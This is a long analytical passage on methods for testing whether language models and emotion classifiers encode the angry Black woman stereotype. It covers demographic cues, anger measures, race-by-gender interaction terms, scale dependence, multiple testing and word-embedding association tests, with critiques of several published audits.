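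In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared demographic cues directly. They gave three models, including GPT-5.2, 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Some requests began with a note giving the user's name, and some with a note that the user was, for example, a Black man. Others began with an earlier conversation or were written in African American Vernacular English. For each cue, the researchers recorded how the answers differed from those to the same requests without it.

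Three lists of names with little overlap changed the answers in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.99). With 50 names for each combination of race and gender, the quirks of single names apparently average out, though averaging wouldn't remove a problem that all the lists share, such as the names being rare. Names and labels for the same race had fairly similar effects (0.84), while the effects of dialect matched those of the other signals poorly (0.49).

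Changing the cue affected the answers more than changing the race did. Answers for Black and White users with the same cue correlated at 0.98, while answers for the same race with different cues correlated at 0.66. A correlation would miss a constant gap between the groups, so the researchers also compared average outcomes. The gap was usually close to zero with names, but often wasn't with labels and dialect. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users. Tests of emotion may be more or less sensitive to the choice of cue than these requests for advice were. Still, it is risky to treat a result from one cue as a result about Black women in general.

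Pronouns convey gender but not race, so a model given "she feels angry" may well default to a White woman, much as Crenshaw said people do when they speak of "women". Phrases such as "my mother" also convey only gender, and they add a family relationship that can have its own emotional associations.

Dialect, by contrast, suggests race but usually not gender. Even race is signaled imperfectly, since many Black Americans don't speak African American Vernacular English and some people who do aren't Black. Translating a sentence into dialect also changes its words and grammar, so the two versions are no longer matched. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) separates dialect from identity by giving models either a stated profile or only the dialect. Its profiles are Black, White and Singaporean and don't specify gender, so using this design to study Black women would require adding a gender cue.

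Photographs show race and gender together, along with age, hair, clothing and other details. Crabtree and colleagues warn that photographs may mix race with other information more than names do. For anger, the main difficulty is facial expression, because a supposedly neutral face can look slightly irritated. Computer-generated faces, like those in *Facing Prejudice*, are easier to match in expression than photographs of real people.

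### Anger, loudness and dominance

A test also has to define anger in a form that a program can count. Many tests use a list of words. For the angry Black woman stereotype, May and colleagues took 18 adjectives from Collins's *Black Sexual Politics*. Only one of them, "angry", names the emotion. "Loud" and "shrill" describe a voice, "hostile" and "abusive" describe how someone treats other people, and "controlling" and "domineering" are about power. The test averages over the list, so "angry" has only one eighteenth of the weight. The test would still come out positive if a model connected Black women's names with loudness and dominance but not with anger.

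The list of opposites, which one of the researchers compiled with an online thesaurus, includes "kind", "friendly" and "pleasant". A model that places Black names near unpleasant words in general would therefore also appear to encode the stereotype.

The 18 adjectives are a reasonable summary of Collins's description, so they suit a study of the whole stereotype. A study of anger alone needs words about anger, such as "furious" and "annoying", which *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) uses in its test sentences.

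Other tests have the model choose from fixed categories, such as anger, fear, joy and sadness, so the result for anger can depend on the scores for other emotions. Suppose a model scores a Black man at 0.40 for anger and 0.20 for sadness, and a Black woman at 0.40 for anger and 0.45 for sadness. If it reports only the highest score, he is labeled angry and she is labeled sad, even though their anger scores are identical. If the categories don't include betrayal or no emotion, the model will probably label some of those cases as anger.

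Intensity scores rate each emotion separately, often from 0 to 1, so the emotions don't compete. The scores can still be inaccurate. Câmara and colleagues trained five models to score anger in English tweets, and the models' scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.37 to 0.59. A model this imprecise may be responding to something other than anger, such as swearing. Also, with thousands of test sentences, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant.

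*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication in which Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications that differed only by name. They found no reliable difference between groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons. But asking for a rating instead of a ranking changed the results about as much as changing the group did.

### Whose anger the test measures

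An anger score can describe the person named in a sentence, the writer, the reader, or someone the named person has upset. Câmara and colleagues trained their models on scores for the anger a tweet's writer expressed. They then applied the models to sentences based on the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of short templates in which the writer is often not the person named.

"Latoya feels angry" describes Latoya's emotion, not necessarily the writer's. Because the sentence states the emotion, the model's anger score should stay the same if Katie replaces Latoya. If the score is higher for Latoya, the model treats the same word as stronger when it describes her. That is relevant to the stereotype, but it doesn't show that the model would predict anger for her if the sentence didn't state it.

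In "Latoya made me feel angry", the writer is angry. Latoya is only the cause, and she may have been calm or done nothing wrong. A higher score for Latoya than for Katie would suggest that the model associates Black women with making other people angry. It could have learned this from the stereotype of the abrasive Black woman, or from text by people who are hostile to Black women. Counting the result as evidence that the model associates Black women with being angry would attribute the writer's emotion to Latoya.

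"I saw Latoya in the market" expresses no emotion, so if the anger score rises when Latoya replaces Katie, the name must be responsible. Of the three, this kind of test is the closest to seeing anger in a neutral face, and the best for checking whether a model adds anger that isn't in the text. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the score could reflect an expectation that Latoya is angry or that the writer is annoyed to see her, or it could be a side effect of a rare name.

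If a model is trained on readers' reactions, an anger label could also mean that a reader might be angry on Latoya's behalf. Tests that use dialect measure something different, because dialect gives information about the writer rather than the person described.

Câmara and colleagues analysed all eleven templates in one regression for each model and emotion. If a model gave Latoya a lower score than Katie in the first sentence and a higher one in the second, the differences could cancel out, and the combined result would show no bias.

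### What a study needs to report

A reader can interpret a result on race, gender and anger only if the study states:

- which groups it compared, and the exact names, labels, dialect or pictures it used for each;
- for names, how reliably people recognise the race, what class they suggest, and how common they are in training text;
- the full list of emotion words, categories or scores, with results for anger kept apart from those for loudness, hostility and dominance;
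- whose emotion each type of sentence measures, with separate results for each type;
- the wording of the question, the form of the answer, and how often the model refused for each group;
- how much the answers vary when the researcher repeats the same prompt, compared on equal terms. Morla and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed noise and no real difference, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups averages about 2.25 times the gap between two runs.

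## Separating a race effect, a gender effect and their combination

Once a researcher has chosen the cues and a measure of anger, the study produces four average scores, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. A few subtractions show whether these scores contain an effect specific to Black women, but researchers often subtract the wrong averages.

### Four averages and the equation behind them

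The usual way to analyse the averages is to fit this equation:

Y = b0 + b1·Black + b2·woman + b3·Black·woman

Y is the anger score. "Black" is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a White one, and "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Their product is therefore 1 only for a Black woman. Filling in the ones and zeros gives each group's average:

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
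| White | b0 | b0 + b2 | b2 |
| Black | b0 + b1 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 | b2 + b3 |
| Black minus White | b1 | b1 + b3 | b3 |

The race gap is b1 among men and b1 + b3 among women, so subtracting the first from the second leaves b3. Subtracting the White gender gap from the Black one also leaves b3. The interaction is thus a difference between two differences:

b3 = (Black women − White women) − (Black men − White men)

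In this equation, b1 is the race gap among men only. The main effect of race, averaged over men and women, is b1 + b3/2, so it is wrong to read b1 as "the effect of race" whenever there is an interaction.

Suppose a classifier marks the following shares of sentences about each group as angry (the figures are invented):

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
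| Black | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Black minus White | +10 points | +10 points | 0 |

Sentences about Black women get the anger label more often than sentences about White women, but the interaction term, b3, is zero because the rate is 10 points higher for Black people than for White people among both women and men. Within each race, the rate is 10 points lower for women than for men.

Black women can score highest of all four groups without an interaction. If the scores are 20 percent for White men, 25 for White women, 30 for Black men and 35 for Black women, the race gap is 10 points for both genders. There can also be an interaction when Black women don't score highest. If the scores are 30 percent for White men, 10 for White women, 40 for Black men and 35 for Black women, the race gap is 25 points among women and 10 among men, so b3 is 15. This second pattern is quite plausible for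 anger, because the general stereotype of women lowers their scores.

Auditors of language models often overlook this. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) criticise a common rule by which auditors report intersectional bias when a group fares worse than each of its identities does alone. They built 150 artificial datasets in which identities had separate effects but never interacted, and checked 738 pairs of identities in each. With the usual kind of significance test, the rule flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, all false positives. Their test, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects, flagged 0.09. When they added real interactions to the data, the common rule detected 32 percent of them, even with an improved significance test, while their test detected 84 percent.

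Looking only at main effects causes the opposite error. If a classifier marks 40 percent of sentences as angry for Black women and 20 percent for Black men, White women and White men, the main effects of race and gender are both 10 points. A report that the classifier rates Black people and women as angrier would be true on average, even though it rates Black men and White women no angrier than White men.

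*How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* discusses a similar case, in which Schulman and colleagues had doctors decide whether to refer simulated patients of different ages, races and genders for cardiac catheterization, an examination of the heart. An additive analysis of the referrals assumed that the effects of race and gender could simply be added together, but later critics of the study pointed out that they could not.

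### The answer depends on the scale

In the first invented example, race and gender don't interact in percentage points. They do interact in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Many statistical methods use the natural logarithm of the odds:

| Group | Rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| White women | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
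| Black men | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Black women | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |

The race gap in log-odds is 0.54 among women and 0.44 among men, a small positive interaction of 0.10. It arises because the same percentage-point difference is larger in log-odds when rates are closer to 0 or 100 percent, so going from 20 to 30 percent is a larger step than going from 30 to 40.

Using ratios of the rates gives a third answer. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formula for two medical treatments, and it also works for race and gender. The formula divides the product of the rates for Black women and White men by the product of the rates for Black men and White women. A result of 1 means no interaction. Here the result is (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.20), or 1.125.

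The interaction can even change sign depending on the scale. If the rate for Black women were 29 percent, the interaction would be −1 percentage point but about +0.05 in log-odds. Using the same four numbers, one researcher could report that the classifier's rate for Black women is lower than expected from the separate race and gender effects, and another that it is higher.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that whenever two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. So if race and gender both change a classifier's anger scores, a claim that they don't interact can be true on at most one of these scales.

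Percentage points are usually the better choice for measuring the effect on people, because they translate directly into how many texts get a wrong label. Health researchers have made the same argument about cases of disease, but most don't follow it. *Intersectionality in quantitative research* (Bauer, Churchill and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 707 articles. Of the 123 studies that tested interactions on a logarithmic scale, only 9 also converted the result to the additive scale.

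Log-odds are more useful than percentages for understanding the classifier, because many classifiers add up evidence in something like log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. Race and gender effects that only add up inside the classifier can therefore look like an interaction in its percentages.

Rounding on a rating scale can also create an interaction. Suppose a model's underlying anger scores are 2.0 for White men, 2.3 for White women, 2.3 for Black men and 2.6 for Black women. These scores are additive, since race and gender each contribute 0.3. If the model has to answer in whole numbers, the scores become 2, 2, 2 and 3, and only Black women get a higher rating. Rahul and colleagues found that rounding answers to a questionnaire scale raised the error rate of every method they tried, including their own.

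Some interactions hold on every scale. If Black and White men have the same rate and Black women have a higher rate than White women, the interaction remains when the rates are converted to odds or ratios. The filmed-outburst experiment by Motro and colleagues found roughly this pattern, since viewers judged Black and White men alike. This pattern is more convincing evidence of an interaction than one in which both race gaps point the same way and differ only in size.

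### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The best-known matched sentences for testing emotion software come from *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). Its Equity Evaluation Corpus has eleven templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Latoya was irritating", and four are neutral, as in "Latoya has two children". Each template is filled with one of 40 first names, ten for each of the four groups, or one of 20 phrases such as "she", "this man" and "my mother", which indicate gender but not race. With 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, this makes 8,640 sentences.

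Kiritchenko and Mohammad slipped the corpus into a 2018 competition in which teams built software to score the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. The teams knew only that there was an extra test set of unknown origin. Fifty teams submitted 219 systems, 46 of which scored anger:

| Comparison | Higher for the first group | Higher for the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black names and White names | 28 | 7 | 11 |
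| Women and men | 21 | 13 | 12 |

Most systems gave higher anger scores to sentences with Black names. Most also gave those sentences higher scores for fear and sadness and lower scores for joy, so the anger result was part of a wider pattern of more negative emotion scores. The differences were small. Among systems that scored Black names higher on anger, the gap averaged 0.008 in the sentence sets where Black names scored higher. However, changing the gender in a single sentence could shift a score by as much as 0.34.

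The tweets that all the teams trained on were probably not the main source of the pattern. Kiritchenko and Mohammad trained a simple system using only the words in those tweets, and it gave slightly higher anger scores to White names and to men. Many of the competing systems also used word vectors or emotion dictionaries built from other text. These are a more likely source, though nobody tested this directly.

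These results can't show how the systems treated Black women, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested race and gender separately. For race, they averaged the scores for Black women's and Black men's names, so a system that scored Black men far above White men and Black women slightly below White women could still be among the 28. For gender, ten of every eleven comparisons used phrases that don't indicate race, such as "my mom" and "my dad". The totals also don't show whether the systems that scored Black names higher were the same ones that scored women higher.

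The systems are also old by the standards of language technology, so the counts are mainly of historical interest. But four years later another team used the same corpus to test the combination of race and gender.

### The finding that Black women score as less angry

Câmara and colleagues trained five models on the competition's tweets. Three used existing language models: BERT, its multilingual version mBERT, and XLM-RoBERTa. They kept these language models unchanged and trained a small network to turn their output into an emotion score. The fourth model averaged fastText word vectors, and the fifth was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that used weighted word counts.

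They ran each model on the corpus and fitted the equation with b3 to its scores, using beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1. They treated a statistically significant b3 as evidence of intersectional bias. For anger, b3 was negative and significant in the three language models. They concluded that this was the opposite of the angry Black woman stereotype, because the models scored sentences about Black women as less angry.

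But a negative b3 means only that Black women score lower than the separate race and gender effects would predict. Their actual position relative to White men is b1 + b2 + b3. For mBERT that is 0.014 + 0.018 − 0.015, or +0.017, so its scores for Black women are higher than those for White men. The same sums for all five models, with White men set at zero, are:

| Model | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction (b3) |
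|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.021 | +0.008 | −0.041 | −0.028 |
| mBERT | +0.018 | +0.014 | +0.017 | −0.015 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | +0.003 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| Word counts | +0.002 | +0.001 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| fastText | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.000 |

The conclusion clearly fits BERT, where Black women score lowest by a good margin. They also score lowest in XLM-RoBERTa, but all four groups are within 0.005 of each other. The conclusion doesn't fit mBERT, where Black women score almost the same as White women and slightly above both groups of men. Câmara and colleagues mentioned that the race and gender coefficients might be absorbing some of the bias, and gave mBERT as an example, but they didn't add up the coefficients.

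The paper makes the same mistake in the other direction with joy. It describes BERT as associating Black women with more joy because the interaction coefficient, b3, is +0.028. Adding the race coefficient (−0.052) and the gender coefficient (−0.005) to b3 puts Black women at −0.029, below both White men and White women.

The most important comparison for the stereotype is the difference between Black and White women, which is b1 + b3. This is −0.020 for BERT, −0.001 for mBERT and −0.005 for XLM-RoBERTa, so none of the three language models scored Black women as angrier than White women. The weaker conclusion that this test found no sign of the stereotype is better supported than the claim that it found the opposite.

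Another of several problems with the coefficients is that their scale is unclear. Beta regression normally works in log-odds, but the paper writes its equation as if the coefficients applied directly to the 0-to-1 score. If they are in log-odds, a coefficient of 0.04 moves a score near the middle of the range by only about 0.01. The signs in the table would be unlikely to change, because effects this small are nearly proportional on the two scales, but the largest gap between any two groups would shrink from 0.049 to about 0.012.

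A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't explain how the researchers coded sentences that give no race, such as "My mother feels angry". These sentences make up a third of the corpus, and the equation has no term for them. The paper defines the race variable as 1 for any sentence about a Black person. If the researchers coded the sentences with no stated race as 0, they counted "she" and "my mother" as White women, and half of the White group consisted of sentences that don't mention race.

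That alone could produce a negative interaction. For example, a model might give 0.40 to every name and to phrases for men, but 0.44 to phrases for women because of how people write about mothers and girlfriends. The "White women" group would then average 0.42 and the other three groups 0.40. The equation would give b2 = +0.02 and b3 = −0.02, even though the model scores Latoya and Katie the same. The measured interactions for BERT and mBERT are about this size. Câmara and colleagues published their code and data, so another researcher could find out whether the phrases cause these interactions by rerunning the analysis on names alone.

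The choice of names matters too. Câmara and colleagues also made versions of the corpus with Latino and Arab names, each with its own list of White names for comparison. Since b2 is the gender gap in the White comparison group, it should stay roughly the same across versions. For anger in mBERT, however, it was +0.018 in the original corpus, −0.014 in the English version with Latino names and −0.012 in the one with Arab names. The White lists in the original and Arab versions share seven of ten women's names and six of ten men's names. Unless the researchers retrained the model in between, replacing the other names moved b2 by 0.030, twice the size of the −0.015 interaction that the paper interprets. That interaction could easily depend on which White names they used.

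Câmara and colleagues suggest that their result fits Walley-Jean's study of young African American women, but a model's score for a sentence containing the name Latoya is not evidence about what women feel.

### The objection that identities don't add up

Câmara and colleagues also acknowledge an objection to the whole approach, raised by the psychologist Lisa Bowleg. Drawing on her research with Black lesbians, Bowleg argued in 2008 that a person's identities depend on each other. Adding up answers to separate survey questions about race, gender and sexuality therefore assumes that these identities are independent, which intersectionality denies. Multiplying the categories in an interaction term doesn't solve this, because the model still estimates separate "Black" and "woman" effects and assigns only what is left over to the combination.

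This objection applies fully to an equation without b3, which forces the average for Black women to equal the sum of the other effects. Bauer and colleagues found that 17 percent of the 681 studies with data in their review used this kind of regression. The objection applies less well to the equation with b3, which has four coefficients for four averages, so it can reproduce any set of averages exactly and requires no assumption about how race and gender combine. Its coefficients are another way to write the gaps between groups, and a reader who dislikes them can look at the four averages instead.

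Another reply is that b3 does not measure intersectionality. Bauer and colleagues describe intersectionality as a framework that shapes which questions researchers ask, and criticise those who treat it as a hypothesis that data could refute. Intersectionality doesn't predict that the group with the most disadvantages always has the worst outcome. *Understanding unequal ageing* likewise argues that a missing interaction doesn't disprove intersectionality, because additive disadvantages can still leave some groups much worse off. On this view, a study of anger that finds b3 = 0 can still be useful, provided it reports the outcome for Black women.

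Rahul and colleagues defend the sum of the race and gender effects as a benchmark by quoting Crenshaw, who wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". If so, an intersectional effect has to exceed that sum. But one phrase from a legal article is a weak basis for a statistical test, and Rahul and colleagues call their approach a working definition rather than the theory's own.

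There is also some evidence that adding separate effects works quite well. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compared the answers of real subgroups in American opinion surveys from 2017 to 2021 with the sum of what each of their characteristics would predict separately. The sums came close in both the direction and the size of the differences. The subgroups still became more distinctive as the number of characteristics rose from one to three, and their squared distance from the average grew 2.5 times. But survey opinions are not stereotypes, and adding up the parts gives the wrong picture of the Sapphire figure.

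Bowleg's objection also applies less to software than to people. A researcher can replace "Black" with "White" in a sentence and leave everything else unchanged, whereas nobody can remove a woman's race and observe what remains of her experience as a woman. The objection still rules out reading b1 as a general race effect, because b1 is only the gap between Black and White men. Câmara and colleagues concede a related point, that their equation makes White men the standard against which everyone else is compared. Choosing a different baseline would change b1 and b2, but not the four averages or the size of b3.

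### Sample size and the number of tests

Interactions are much harder to detect than main effects. If each of the four groups has n people and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the main effect of race has a standard error of σ/√n, because it compares two groups of 2n people. The interaction has a standard error of 2σ/√n, because it adds and subtracts the averages of four groups of n people. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people, and an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

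If anger rates are around 30 percent, a study needs about 160 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a main effect of 10 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points, it needs about 650 per group, or 2,600 in total. The filmed-outburst experiment had about 38 viewers for each version of the film. In a study that small, failing to find a significant interaction is weak evidence that there is none, and the size of any significant interaction is likely to be overestimated.

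The 8,640 sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus contain only ten Black women's names, each repeated in 144 sentences. If a model scores "Ebony", which is also a colour and a magazine, in an odd way, this may affect all 144 sentences with that name. An analysis that treats the sentences as independent will then overstate the certainty of its conclusions about Black women in general. Adding more names would help, but adding sentences with the same names or asking one model the same question many times would not.

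Some researchers compare significance levels instead of testing for an interaction. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a version of BERT for medical text. One word association was just significant for Black women (t = −2.095, p = 0.050) and not significant for Black men (t = −0.979, p = 0.340), and the paper describes it as specific to Black women. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, they differ by about 0.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large more than 40 percent of the time if the true effects were equal, so the effect may well be real in both groups or in neither.

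Running many tests creates the opposite risk, of finding interactions that aren't there. With 20 independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. To reduce this risk, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For their 438 tests, they required a p-value below about 0.0001.

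Câmara and colleagues don't describe any correction for multiple testing. Their tables contain 60 coefficients for Black and White names and 300 in total, and mark results as significant at thresholds as loose as 0.10. If no effects existed, about 30 of the 300 would still be marked significant. The three negative interactions for anger all passed the stricter threshold of 0.01, so they are unlikely to be due to chance if their standard errors are right, which is a big assumption given the repeated names.

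The Bonferroni correction is so strict that, with hundreds of tests, it will miss many real interactions. A milder alternative, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false positives among the results a study reports. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used it to study film recommendations. They gave five language models conversations with hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and measured how far the suggested films matched stereotypes. In Llama-3-8B, hints that the user was Black instead of White raised the share of films matching racial stereotypes by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, and by 10 when they suggested a man. This was one of only 12 interactions across all five models that remained significant after the correction.

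Yan and colleagues also found that two kinds of hint together changed the recommendations 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of their separate effects. This may be partly because they measured change as a distance, which can't be negative. Each separate effect therefore includes some of the change that any rewording of the conversation would cause, and the sum counts that change twice.

Rahul and colleagues also found few interactions. They had 13 open language models fill in psychological questionnaires about invented Indian people and controlled the chance of even one false positive across all 738 pairs of identities. On average, 3.0 percent of the pairs showed an interaction, compared with 7.1 percent under the common rule with the same statistical treatment. The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was the largest in every model.

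Neither study measured anger or Black women's names, but both suggest that real interactions are less common than one would expect from lists of group differences. A researcher interested in the angry Black woman stereotype can avoid most of the multiple-testing problem by choosing one comparison and one scale before seeing the data. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé-screening software, instead labelled its interaction tests exploratory and used the ordinary 0.05 threshold. It found significant interactions between race and gender in several models, but these are better treated as leads for a new study than as established effects.

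## Association tests on word and sentence vectors

Researchers test whether word vectors link Black women with anger by measuring how close women's names lie to words such as "angry" and "calm". They need this measure because word vectors, unlike classifiers, don't provide a score for each sentence that can be averaged by group. May and colleagues used the method in 2019 to test for the angry Black woman stereotype, and others soon published variations. These early studies tested software from 2014 to 2019, which is far weaker than the chatbots of 2026. Their results are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

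### How words become vectors

GloVe, a method from 2014, starts by counting how often each pair of words appears close together in a large collection of text. It gives every word a list of numbers, random at first, and adjusts the lists until they reproduce the counts as well as possible. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar lists. May and colleagues used a version with 300 numbers per word, computed from 840 billion words of web pages.

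Each list works like an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows, u and v, point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and |u| is the length of the arrow u. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

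A high cosine between two words' vectors means that the words appear in similar contexts, which isn't the same as having similar meanings. "Calm" and "angry" both describe moods and fit into many of the same sentences, so their vectors can be close. An association test therefore often depends on small differences between cosines.

### The formulas and a small example

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test in 2017 and modeled it on the Implicit Association Test. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) explains that people react faster to pairs of words that are close in meaning, so the closeness of two vectors can replace a reaction time.

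The test compares two equally large sets of names, X and Y, using two sets of attribute words, A and B. For the angry Black woman stereotype, X holds White women's names and Y Black women's names, while B holds the stereotype's adjectives and A their opposites. Each name w gets a score:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The test statistic compares the two sets of names:

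S = (sum of s over X) − (sum of s over Y)

The effect size d expresses the gap in standard deviations:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all names)

A positive d means that Black women's names lean towards the stereotype more than White women's names do. Here is an example with two names per group and invented cosines:

| Name | calm | quiet | angry | loud | s |
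|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 |
| Emily | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Latoya | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02 |
| Keisha | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 − 0.22 = −0.04 |

S is 0.14 − (−0.06), or 0.20. The average score is 0.07 for the White names and −0.03 for the Black names, a difference of 0.10. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.0632, so d is 0.10/0.0632, or 1.58.

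A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce a gap this large. It divides the same names into two equal groups in every possible way, ignoring race, and computes S each time. The p-value is the share of divisions with an S at least as large as that of the real division. Four names can be divided in six ways, and the real division has the largest S, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. With so few names, even a perfect separation can't be significant. Fifteen names per group can be divided in about 155 million ways, so May and colleagues drew 99,999 divisions at random.

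The effect size d does not show which set of words produces the difference between the names. In the example, the White names have an average cosine of 0.26 with the calm words and the Black names 0.17, while the averages for the angry words are nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.20. Nine tenths of the gap comes from the White names being closer to "calm" and "quiet". Someone who saw only the d of 1.58 would probably misread it as showing that Latoya and Keisha are close to "angry".

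The effect size also doesn't show how large the gap is. If every cosine were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.58, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Since that standard deviation is calculated across both groups together, d must lie between −2 and 2. Psychologists usually divide by the spread within each group, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable to these.

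### The angry Black woman test

May and colleagues used 15 Black women's names, such as Aisha, Keisha and Latoya, and 15 White women's names, such as Allison, Emily and Katie. They compared these with the 18 adjectives from Collins and 18 opposites. Some entries in the full lists, which are in the paper's supplementary materials, are awkward choices. The Black name Precious is also a pleasant adjective, and the opposites include "servile" and "submissive", which are unflattering. Using a fixed list limits the test to traits its compilers thought of, unlike methods that discover traits from the text itself.

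They tested seven sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The simplest one averages the GloVe vectors of the sentence's words. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder are neural networks trained on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. ELMo, GPT and BERT are early language models trained to predict words.

Each encoder received the names and adjectives alone, and then in short sentences meant to add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Latoya" and "Latoya is here". The effect sizes were:

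| Encoder | Words alone | In sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 1.10* | 0.62** |
| InferSent | 1.18* | 0.98** |
| GenSen | 1.57** | 1.05** |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| ELMo | 0.53 | 0.52* |
| GPT | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| BERT | −0.32 | −0.17 |

One asterisk marks significance at the 0.01 level, and two mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The association is clear in InferSent, GenSen and averaged GloVe, partial in ELMo, and absent in the other three.

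For averaged GloVe vectors, the effect is smaller for sentences than for single words, but more statistically significant. It is smaller partly because "This is Latoya" and "This is Katie" share two of their three words, so their averages are very similar. It is more significant at least partly because the permutation test treats each sentence as a separate case, so eight sentences per name turn 15 names into 120 cases. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has the same problem with repeated names.

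The test includes no men, so it measures only the racial gap among women. May and colleagues reasonably describe the stereotype as an intersectional bias, but their test can't show an interaction between race and gender in the vectors.

A researcher could fill this gap by repeating the test with the same adjectives and the names of Black and White men. The comparison would have to use the average scores s, because each d is divided by its own standard deviation, so the difference between two d values means little.

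### Reading a name inside its sentence

Later in 2019, Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, argued that the vector of a whole sentence can obscure a bias. GloVe has one fixed vector per word, but BERT and GPT compute a new vector for each word every time, depending on the words around it. Tan and Celis therefore took only the vector of "Latoya" from "This is Latoya". They ran the angry Black woman test with all three kinds of vector:

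| Model | Name alone | Whole sentence | Name inside its sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 1.10 | 0.62 | – |
| ELMo | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| BERT, base size | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.34 |
| BERT, large size | 1.69 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| GPT | −0.79 | −0.82 | 1.04 |
| GPT-2, small | 0.87 | −0.70 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, medium | 0.21 | −0.92 | −0.28 |

Only the base-size BERT gives roughly the same result each time. With the same names and adjectives, GPT's result changes from a fairly strong anti-stereotypical association to a strong stereotypical one. Across all their tests of these language models, Tan and Celis found 93 cases with a significant result for the sentence vector, the vector of the name inside the sentence, or both. The two vectors agreed in only 35 of those cases.

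Neither the word vector nor the sentence vector is obviously the right choice. When BERT splits a name into pieces, Tan and Celis used the vector of the first piece. BERT splits Black women's names more often than White women's, so the test can compare a fragment such as "La" with a whole name. The surrounding pieces influence the fragment's vector, but the comparison is still uneven.

### Why two papers disagree about BERT

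For the large BERT with the name alone, Tan and Celis found an effect of 1.69, which suggests a severe stereotype. May and colleagues found −0.32, which suggests a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Yet both papers used the same test material and the same "large, cased" version of BERT, and they describe taking its sentence vector in the same way.

The two papers' figures for averaged GloVe and ELMo match almost exactly, so the word lists and formulas can't explain the gap. It probably comes from how each team ran BERT. The GPT figures also differ (−0.79 against 0.08), and Tan and Celis say they ran GPT with a different software library. Libraries can prepare text differently, for instance by converting names to lower case or not, and this might greatly change a small model's results. But this is a guess, since neither paper explains the difference.

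Some of Tan and Celis's other figures for the large BERT also look wrong. In the sentence-level test with pleasant and unpleasant words, White men's names differ greatly from Black women's names (1.68) and hardly at all from White women's (−0.05). White and Black women's names should therefore differ greatly too, but the paper reports 0.00 for that comparison. The angry Black woman test has the same suspicious 0.00. It would be unwise to rely on either the 1.69 or the −0.32 until someone reruns the test.

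### Comparisons with White men

Tan and Celis also compared White men's names with those of Black men, White women and Black women. These tests use pleasant and unpleasant words, so they measure general negativity, not anger. The gap was usually largest for Black women, and Tan and Celis conclude that Black women face more bias than Black people or women as a group. However, separate race and gender effects could add up to the same result.

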